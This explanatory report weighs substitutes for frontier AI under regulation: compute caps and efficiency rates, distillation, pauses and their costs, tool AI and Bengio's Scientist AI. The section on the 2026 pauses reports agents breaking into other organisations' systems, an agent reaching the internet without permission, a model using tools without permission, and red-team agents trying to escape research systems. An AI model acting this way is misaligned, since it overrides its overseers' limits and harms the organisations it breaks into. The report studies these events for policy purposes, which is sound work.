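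This result depends heavily on *k*, which the team estimated from only 12 models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a gain of 4× a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1× and 50×.

The highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several test scores, it measures how fast the smallest amount of compute any model had needed to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement of the data was about 60×. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000×. The author's best guess was 20×, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

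MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures *catch-up*, or how little compute later developers need to repeat what somebody has already achieved. Catch-up includes help from existing models and improvements in the later stages of training. Ho and colleagues excluded models that they knew had learned from stronger ones, and the 2024 paper ignored the later stages of training. Some of the measured catch-up may also not be real, because newer models have often been trained more on the kinds of test used to compare them.

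A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that its estimate relied on wasteful models such as Grok 3, which any competent follower could match with much less compute. When the author removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× per year, but the median stayed at 16×. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. He predicted that the compute needed to reach one demanding test score would fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026, while the author predicted twentyfold.

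Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates for pre-training and finds that their combined error ranges run from 1.1× to 300× a year. With those rates, the formula gives a delay of between eight months and 41 years for the example capability under a cap of 10^25. The lowest rate reflects Parker Whitfill's argument that the 2024 paper may have overstated the growth rate as much as ninefold, because it treated all developers as equally efficient at any given time. The review's own guess is that the true rate, including all stages of training, is about 10× a year, and probably between 2× and 50×.

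### Other routes to capability with less training

A developer can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a small model by using the outputs of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. The stronger model supplies worked answers to imitate, so the small model does not have to work everything out from raw text. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of its training compute. This more than thirtyfold reduction would take about three years at the 2024 paper's rate of progress.

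A cap that counts only the final training run would leave out the compute used to train the stronger model from which a smaller one is distilled. Regulators could count both, but developers often distill another company's model and may not know how much compute it took to train. Companies can also slow distillation by restricting who may use their models.

Developers can also let a model do more computation each time somebody uses it. Reasoning models, for example, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that switching to reasoning models helps about as much as using ten times the pre-training compute. The extra steps make answers slower and more expensive, which raises the compliance cost of relying on a smaller model. These drawbacks do much less to reduce harm leakage, because a criminal who needs only a few good answers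 can afford them.

Reasoning models depend on better *post-training*, the stage after pre-training in which developers reward a model for good answers or train it on expert examples. Until recently, this stage used a small share of training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it below 10 per cent of pre-training compute for the vast majority of the models it covers. Developers can therefore do a lot to improve a model after pre-training while staying under a compute cap, even one that counts both stages.

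### How far the followers are behind

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly followers currently catch up. Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it measured the lag from the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. If an open model must score higher to count as having caught up, the lag rises to six months.

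The true gap is probably wider, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers have not seen, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that open models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

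Open models need not be small, but several of the best recent ones used modest amounts of compute:

| Open-weight model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

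A cap of 10^25 would have allowed all four models, and a cap of 10^24 would have allowed none. At the higher cap, users would at first have lost perhaps half a year to a year of progress. Compliance would have been a small burden, but the cap would also have been of little benefit to anyone worried about what the best models of mid-2025 could do.

### Whether efficiency would keep rising under a cap

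These lags and rates come from a period when the largest training runs kept growing. Some of the progress in efficiency may depend on that growth, which a cap would limit.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023, which the 2024 paper estimated at about 22,000-fold. They removed recent improvements from a small *Transformer*, the type of network behind most current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. These improvements accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. With improvements from other studies included, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

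Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at several scales. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the scale of models in 2023 gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of this gain came from two changes: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

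If this is right, much of the apparent stream of inventions was the growing benefit of two old ones as developers used more compute. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a modern design called a mixture of experts appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, because developers keep training larger versions, but it is always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A cap on training compute would stop the yearly gain. The team concludes that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow progress in algorithms.

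*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that model, capabilities would eventually stop rising under a fixed compute cap, no matter how many better algorithms researchers discovered.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is so strong. Gundlach's team ran its experiments at no more than about 10^18 FLOP, so its results for large models are extrapolated far beyond the data. The 2024 paper reported that the same effect was negligible in its own data. Gundlach's study also stops in 2023 and does not test better training data, which Epoch's review describes as a major source of recent gains. According to the review, capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends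 mainly on scale.

Researchers also need compute to find improvements. Some methods show their benefit only in large experiments, so a cap could keep researchers from noticing them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the Transformer brought a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, while some advances that depend on scale brought little benefit in small tests or made models worse. But a cap on each training run does not limit the number of runs. A company that had planned one run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could instead do 50 runs of 10^25 FLOP and learn a good deal about how to use that amount well.

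A cap on training compute would also give companies a stronger reason to make their models more efficient. They can now improve their next models by buying more chips, but under a cap they would have to compete mainly through better methods and data. The theory of induced innovation predicts that more research would go into efficiency, as it went into CFC substitutes after 1987. DeepSeek's work on the H800 is a small example of engineers responding to a limit this way. AI systems that can do research themselves might speed this up, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want a halt before such systems exist.

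In the long run, a cap on training compute would weaken distillation the most. Developers could still distill existing frontier models, but no stronger ones would appear. The rates of 16× and 60× therefore apply best to capabilities that some model already has. The lower rates are probably a better guide for capabilities beyond the existing frontier.

### Replacing the frontier or following it

Small models today mostly repeat what larger ones did some months earlier. Under a cap, the best permitted models would become the frontier, so it matters how fast they would improve without larger models to follow. Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models have gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and that they would still gain about 0.3 points a year with training compute held fixed. The second estimate is very uncertain,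 with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 points, and it assumes that efficiency gains do not depend on scale. If Gundlach's team is right, the true figure is probably towards the lower end.

Users would therefore lose little from a cap at first and more later. In the first year or two, smaller models would do most of what people had wanted from the larger ones. After that, the gap between what developers could have built and what they were allowed to build would keep growing. Users might not notice this loss, because their models would still be getting better every year. That would weaken the pressure for repeal, although the companies that had planned larger models would be aware of the loss.

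Harm leakage depends on which danger the cap is meant to prevent. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, a cap only postpones it. Once small models reach that level, leakage is complete and the harm is possibly greater than without a cap, because many more people can afford to train them. The delay is still valuable if governments use it to prepare defences. If the danger comes from systems far more capable than today's, slowing progress by half could delay it longer than the formula suggests, since there would be no stronger model to copy. In both cases, a fixed cap gradually becomes less effective even if everyone complies with it.

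### Changing what the rule limits

Regulators could lower the cap as efficiency rises. To hold capability constant, they would have to lower it by the same factor as the fall in compute needed to reach that capability. MIRI's cap of 10^24 would reach 10^22, the level below which the treaty requires no monitoring, in 4.2 years if efficiency rises 3× a year and in 1.7 years if it rises 16× a year. The draft treaty lets governments change the thresholds after it takes effect, so they could in principle keep up, as members of the Montreal Protocol did by adjusting the dates for listed chemicals.

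A falling cap would be harder politically than the computer export limit of the 1990s, which officials kept raising. Each year it would forbid more developers from doing what they had done legally the year before, starting with a handful of large companies and eventually reaching universities and small firms. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers or that it would be right to try.

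A limit on capability would avoid this problem, because it would cover a dangerous model however little compute its training used. It resembles the EU's rule on the warming potential of refrigerants, which applied even to molecules nobody had yet invented. But chemists can measure a gas before a factory makes it in quantity, whereas developers usually learn what a model can do only after training it. Scher and colleagues argue that this is too late for the most dangerous systems, since nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Capability measurements are also imprecise. Epoch's margin of error for Grok 4 spans about ten points, more than the average gap between the best open and closed models. It might be more practical for regulators to use training compute to choose which models to test, and then use the test results to decide what developers may do with them.

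Some laws base their requirements on the size of the developer, such as SB 53, which reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company cannot escape such a rule by making its models more efficient. A limit on the company's total research compute would also restrict the many smaller experiments that a cap on single runs permits. Rules for large developers suit dangers that only the richest developers can create, but they do little about followers, which are often smaller companies and may need only a fraction of the leader's compute to reach the same capability a year later.

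MIRI's treaty would restrict research as well. Scher and colleagues base their case partly on the gain of 3× a year and partly on the risk of sudden jumps, since the Transformer alone brought a gain of about 7× by one estimate. They also worry that very different methods might need far less compute. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A month later, MIRI published its estimate of 16× to 60×. If that is closer to the truth, a cap without research limits would fail much sooner than they assumed.

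How well research limits would work depends on where efficiency comes from. If Gundlach's team is right, a cap on training compute would by itself remove much of the progress, and regulators would mainly need to watch for a rare invention on the scale of the Transformer. If better data is the main source, limiting research is much harder. Developers improve data by filtering text, writing examples and collecting expert answers, and they do the same work for the specialised systems that MIRI's treaty would allow. An inspector can more easily check whether a training run uses an approved algorithm than whether somebody has chosen its data unusually well.

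## Already-trained AI models during a pause in frontier training

A *pause* halts the training of more capable frontier models while existing models stay in use, whereas a cap on training compute still lets developers make better models below the limit. During a pause, users would have to rely mostly on models that companies had trained before it began. Supporters argue that users would lose little, because they have so far found only a fraction of what existing models can do for them.

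### The "AI summer"

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, made this argument in an open letter in March 2023. It asked developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months. Meanwhile, it said, people could "enjoy a long AI summer" by using existing systems well. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that its proposal did not cover the use of systems already on the market. *AI Summer Harvest*, a blog post about the metaphor, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, making a similar appeal on a podcast.

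In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, suggested in its post *How to pace the US frontier* that the American government could make AI companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The companies would have none left for training, but they could keep earning money from their existing models.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now wants AI development to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because AI has great benefits. He expects AI to help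 cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If those cures depend on future models, patients would bear much of the harm from a long pause.

Developers ignored the 2023 letter's call for a six-month pause. Amodei notes that the models of that year could not act coherently as *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Companies now sell their models largely on this ability. A six-month pause might have delayed agents by half a year at most, but one lasting until today would have left users without them.

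### How much value is untapped

Companies still seem to have a lot of room to make more use of existing models. In July 2026, 22 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. In a McKinsey survey published in August, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect from AI on their profits. Hepburn argues in *The Three Clock Problem* that companies' ability to turn AI into finished work has barely changed in three years, even though the models have improved quickly.

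But the same figures could mean that existing models aren't good enough. A firm that tried AI and earned nothing from it may only need better staff training and software, and then a pause would do it little harm. But if it needs a model that makes fewer mistakes, the untapped value would have to come from future models. Researchers could distinguish these cases by watching what firms do with one unchanging model for several years, but AI companies have replaced their models too often for that.

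An example with invented numbers shows why the length of a pause matters. Suppose that people get 100 worth of value from AI this year. With new models, the value would grow by 60 per cent a year. With existing models alone, it would grow by 20 per cent, as more people adopted them and learned to use them well:

| Year | Value with new models | Value with existing models | Loss | Loss as a share |
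|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 120 | 40 | 25% |
| 2 | 256 | 144 | 112 | 44% |
| 3 | 410 | 173 | 237 | 58% |

Users lose 40 in value during a one-year pause, and almost three times as much during a second year. As under a compute cap, many might not notice the loss, because the value they get would still be growing.

The losses also continue after the pause ends. If growth returned to 60 per cent after one year, users would get 192 in the second year instead of 256. They would remain about seven months behind until developers caught up.

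The result depends heavily on how fast value would grow without new models. At 45 per cent a year, the loss would be 15 in the first year and 46 in the second. At 5 per cent, it would be 55 and 146. Nobody has measured this rate, and the adoption figures are compatible with all three rates.

### The pauses of 2026

Several companies stopped some of their training in 2026, mostly after losing control of their agents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The pause covered *reinforcement learning*, the part of post-training that relies on rewards. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks.

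On 20 September, an OpenAI agent reached the internet without permission. Monitoring caught the incident quickly, but the agent kept running for about two and a half hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed on 1 October. By then, OpenAI had barred the models from the internet during training, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

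On 30 November, Amodei announced the latest pause, in which Anthropic put off pre-training its next model from November to January. The company may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells.

| Company and time | What stopped | For how long | Next models released |
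|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for new releases | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra, early September |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November |

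Customers saw almost no loss when frontier training paused, because they kept the models they had and companies kept releasing new ones they had trained earlier. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol in the middle of its own September pause. Most users would notice a pause only if it outlasted this supply of nearly finished models.

The effect on revenue is harder to determine because OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, each pause was short, and new products were raising sales at the same time. In a prospectus filed in October, before its shares went on sale, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

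An earlier delay provides slightly better evidence. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, reports that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later said that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. So even a delay in selling a finished model can weaken a developer's competitive position, although its customers may hardly notice.

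These pauses are a poor guide to a longer one because they barely slowed AI down. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continued during Anthropic's delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would set dangerous capabilities back by two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Users would lose little from a pause that had so little effect on progress, whether or not existing models were a good substitute for new ones.

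Outsiders also cannot confirm that Anthropic really waited, because, as *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, none of them saw the original schedule. A reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one generation and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Anthropic probably did change its schedule, since it had already mentioned the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, but outsiders cannot tell how much training it gave up.

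### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, which was the closest customers came to losing something. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could continue a task or use outside tools without permission.

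The next day, the company released GPT-6.1 Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, OpenAI describes it as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra, its best released model, in coding, computer use and professional work. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's prices. By OpenAI's figures, Sol matched Astra on one coding test and came within 2.1 points of it on a test of computer use, at about a seventh of the cost per task. Astra scored higher on a science test, but cost $23.80 per task to Sol's $5.47.

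Sol was a good substitute for businesses that mainly wanted inexpensive coding help. But OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody outside the company knows how much more the shelved model could have done, so we cannot work out the compliance cost. Some customers might not have wanted that model anyway because of how it behaved.

Sol was also a new model, so the episode is weak evidence about relying on old ones. A rule against training *more capable* frontier models might still let companies train models like Sol, which offer existing frontier capabilities at a lower price. If so, users would gain more during a pause than they would from wider adoption alone. Banning such models too would make it easier to check that nobody was training a stronger model under another name, but users would lose the savings.

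The shelved model also shows that companies can keep a trained model off the market, so the best permitted alternative during a pause is the best model that people can buy. Hepburn observes that access to the strongest models has recently become more limited.

### Costs to developers and investors

Investors have paid for AI companies' future models as well as the ones they sell today, so a pause that costs users little could still be very costly to shareholders. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026) tries to estimate the difference. Its author, an investor who has been selling some AI shares for fear of a pause, imagined an international agency enforcing drastic limits for two years from the start of 2028. He assumed that spending on training would fall by 90 per cent and that AI capabilities would improve at a fifth of their normal speed. These are the median falls in market value:

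| Group of companies | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 69% | 64% |
| Chipmakers | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | 44% | 34% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| S&P 500 companies outside AI | 12% | 0.6% |

Companies outside AI, most of which use it, recover nearly all their losses within a year. AI companies and their suppliers bear about 98 per cent of the remaining loss.

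The size of these falls depends on some extreme assumptions. The author assumes that, without a pause, markets in 2028 would expect economic growth to reach 30 per cent a year by 2040, so share prices based on that expectation could fall a long way. A reader objected that the model treats the stock market as the economy, since money that leaves AI shares moves into other businesses. That objection strengthens the contrast between AI companies and everyone else, which is more believable than the exact percentages.

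In these estimates, the length of the pause has little effect on the initial fall in share prices. A one-year pause lowers the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 27.5 per cent at first, and a four-year pause by 29.6 per cent. This is partly because the author assumes that regulation will halve the pace of progress after the pause ends, and investors react to that prospect immediately. Users lose much less from a short pause than from a long one, but investors may care more about what they expect after the pause than about its length.

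That would help explain why Anthropic's shares did not fall when it announced its delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the newly listed shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement. Still, investors evidently did not expect the voluntary six-week delay to lead to a long restriction.

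A long pause could also hurt developers by driving down prices. Each company now charges more for its best model until competitors catch up. If nobody could train a better one, competitors would eventually match it and prices would fall. Companies would also move chips from training to serving customers, which would lower prices further. For users, the lower prices would make existing models a better substitute for new ones.

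Becker's theory of pressure groups would predict that a few rich companies would strongly oppose a long pause while many users stayed indifferent. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that lobbying will get stronger as AI becomes more valuable, so a government that intends to pause should do it early. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* predicts that pressure to weaken a pause would be only moderate, because many voters worried about their jobs would support the pause.

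Some people in the industry want to slow down. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to support an international system for controlling the pace of development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but each would lose too much by slowing down alone. Amodei says coordination would let them take more care without giving up commercial advantage. DuPont preferred an international limit on CFCs for a similar reason. But DuPont had new chemicals to sell under the limit, while an AI developer in a full pause would have only its old models to sell, in competition with rivals' close copies of them.

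### Rivals who keep training

If only one company pauses, its customers can switch to a competitor's newer model with little loss. The pause also adds little safety, since the competitor may soon build whatever the first company held back. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that paused alone for a year could therefore lose its whole lead.

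The same problem arises if the United States pauses without China. The AI Futures Project replies that an American pause would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and fewer new methods to steal. This argument is plausible for about the first year, but less so once Chinese developers catch up with the existing frontier.

Lifland accepts that the American lead over China is too short for the many years of slowdown he thinks are necessary. He would pause research on making AI more capable as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed, he would let development resume, but as slowly as the United States could go without losing to China. Under this plan, much of the benefit of an American pause would depend on the negotiations.

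### Risks from existing models

Existing models can do harm. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. A pause in training would not by itself make existing models safer. If companies used all their chips to serve customers, the models would become cheaper to use, including for criminals.

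Supporters of a pause reply that it gives companies time to fix such problems. OpenAI used some of its 11 days to have teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and the company fixed these before it resumed training. Most of the incidents on KTVU's list happened while companies were testing their models. A strict pause would reduce the risk of such incidents, though it could limit useful safety testing.

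A cheaper substitute may be less safe than the model it replaces. In OpenAI's stress test of computer use, Sol failed 4.3 per cent of the time, compared with 17.4 per cent for the earlier GPT-6 Sol and 2.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. If customers give Sol far more work because it is cheap, the total number of failures could rise.

Keeping existing models in use during a pause causes little harm leakage if the pause is meant to prevent only the dangers of much more capable models. But if the aim is to stop AI agents from breaking into computers, leakage is already high, because existing agents can do that.

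### What a pause would have to stop

Post-training and better tools can keep improving an existing model, so the effect of a pause depends heavily on how it is defined. In 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, while Anthropic postponed pre-training. Either company could have said it had paused while still doing the kind of training the other had stopped.

Requiring companies to use all their chips for outside customers would cover both stages of training, but the AI Futures Project still sees ways around it. A company could ask a customer to produce training data and send it back, or could train later on records of how customers used its models. The group would ban both and give auditors access to the companies. It admits that companies could also stockpile training data before the pause and that human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

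Users lose more under a broader ban. Some of the 20 per cent yearly growth in the example would come from better post-training and tools. If a ban on post-training cut growth to 10 per cent, the loss would rise from 40 to 50 in the first year and from 112 to 135 in the second. A narrower ban would reduce the loss but let capabilities keep rising.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both favour another kind of limit, which lets customers use the newest models but restricts how the models' own developers use them. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and the AI Futures Project suggests about nine months.

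Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait, if it applied to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. His estimate is very uncertain, but two months is far longer than the two or three days he expects from Anthropic's six-week delay. Customers would lose little at first because they could use each new model immediately. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as research, which Anthropic decides for itself under its present rule.

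### When training resumes

Progress could jump when a pause ends. Researchers would have had time to think of better methods, chipmakers would have kept selling chips, and companies might have training data ready. In the example, the value of AI after a two-year pause would have to grow by 184 per cent in one year to catch up to where it would have been without the pause.

A jump like that would give users much of what they had missed, but it could bring back the danger faster than people could adapt. Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Governments could also let training restart gradually. After a full pause, the AI Futures Project would let companies use about 5 per cent of their computing power to make models more capable, with 25 per cent for published safety research and the rest for customers. A gradual restart would prevent much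 of the jump, but users would wait longer for the improvements they had missed, and developers would have reason to keep fighting the restriction after the pause ended.

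## Narrower and safer-by-design AI systems as a substitute for frontier AI

A pause would leave people with older general models, and a compute cap would leave them with smaller ones. Governments could also permit a different kind of AI, such as systems that do one job very well or that answer questions but take no actions. How much people would lose by switching depends on what they wanted from frontier AI.

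### Specialised scientific systems

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known narrow system that scientists badly wanted. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists often spent months or years working out one shape in the laboratory. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to change together are probably close in the folded protein. In a blind test in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind has since released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

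Biologists still have to decide which protein matters in a disease, read the literature and plan trials, because AlphaFold cannot do these tasks. They increasingly use general models to help.

General models have beaten specialised ones on some tasks. In 2023, Microsoft researchers used careful prompting to get GPT-4 to answer 90 per cent of a standard set of medical exam questions correctly. Google's medical model, Med-PaLM 2, had scored 86.5 per cent. This is weak evidence against narrow systems, because Med-PaLM 2 was itself a general language model with extra medical training, and both models are now old. Narrow systems have done best where the data are not mainly text, as with protein structures, or where a program can search millions of possibilities, as in chess. A general model would normally run AlphaFold or a similar program to predict a protein's shape, so the two kinds of system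 are complements as well as substitutes, as iPS cells and embryonic stem cells are.

### Tool AI and AI services

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants to ban only systems that combine autonomy, generality and very high capability. He calls the permitted systems *tool AI* in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (first posted in 2023, revised in March 2025). He is least worried about systems with just one of the three properties, such as a program that bids in auctions on its own. He would also allow systems with two, such as a very capable general "oracle" that only answers questions, but thinks they need much more care.

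In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little. Human physicists and doctors already exist, he writes, and powerful tools would let them do far more. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer. He also wants anything a tool does on its own to come with a guarantee that states the probability of failure and gives a reason to believe that figure. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but he admits that doing the same for large AI systems is very ambitious.

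Aguirre suggests making tools more useful by combining AI components and ordinary software into larger systems that people can monitor. Such a system could be both general and highly capable even if none of its parts were. It would then lack only autonomy, which may be the easiest of the three properties to add.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described a similar arrangement as a way AI might develop, but did not propose a ban. In his Comprehensive AI Services model, many systems together automate the tasks people want done, including the development of new AI. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. In a passage quoted by the EA Forum, Drexler called agents one "class of service-providing products". He did not think progress depended on them.

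A full set of AI services could do almost everything except pursue open-ended goals. But a law that permitted only bounded services would be easy to get around. A company could sell a one-hour service that ends by ordering the next one, and the chain would behave much like an agent with no time limit. Since 2019, developers have instead come to train one general model and sell it for thousands of tasks, so a law that restricted general models but permitted services would force companies to rebuild much of what they sell.

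### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, wants to build a system that predicts and explains but has no goals. He and his colleagues proposed this *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and that June he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. Its core is the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the Predictor might assign 5 per cent. The design has three stages:

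1. Software sorts the training data into facts, such as direct measurements and proven theorems, and records of what people have said. If a company claims that its product is safe, the data show only that the company made the claim.
2. The Predictor learns to estimate how likely statements are, given this evidence. Training rewards it for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happens after somebody acts on its answers.
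3. Before releasing an answer, a separate program asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the risk of harm. If the increase is too large, the user gets no prediction.

The first stage is meant to keep the Predictor from copying the goals and deceptions in human writing. The second removes any reward for manipulating people.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the test for the third stage. If *p* is the probability of harm when the program releases an answer and *q* is the probability when it does not, then:

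increase in risk = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*))

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 30 per cent chance that answering would lead to harm. If the chance without an answer were 1 per cent, the increase would score about 3.7. Because the scale reflects proportional changes, raising a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 scores 2.3, while raising it from 30 to 35 per cent scores only 0.2. A threshold of 1 would block an answer that caused the first increase and release one that caused the second, although the second adds far more expected harm.

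The same paper argues that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Its main result is:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with a similar level of error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and his colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot might take 100 wrong safety judgements about each one. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

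The paper presents that figure only as an illustration, and the figure depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. But many errors in a neural network can share one cause. A Predictor that failed to recognise a subtle kind of manipulation might make all 10,000 mistakes for that reason alone. The theorem does not assume independence, but nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice. The paper also lacks a finished algorithm for sorting the data and leaves experiments to later work. An outside review, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), calls the approach an architectural bet.

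### LawZero's money and first product

LawZero started with 15 employees and $30 million, enough for about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It had about 40 employees by July 2026, when Nvidia donated computing resources. In September, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in funding (LawZero, 2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec* reports that Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million. The total is a little over US$200 million, or about 2 per cent of what Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2023.

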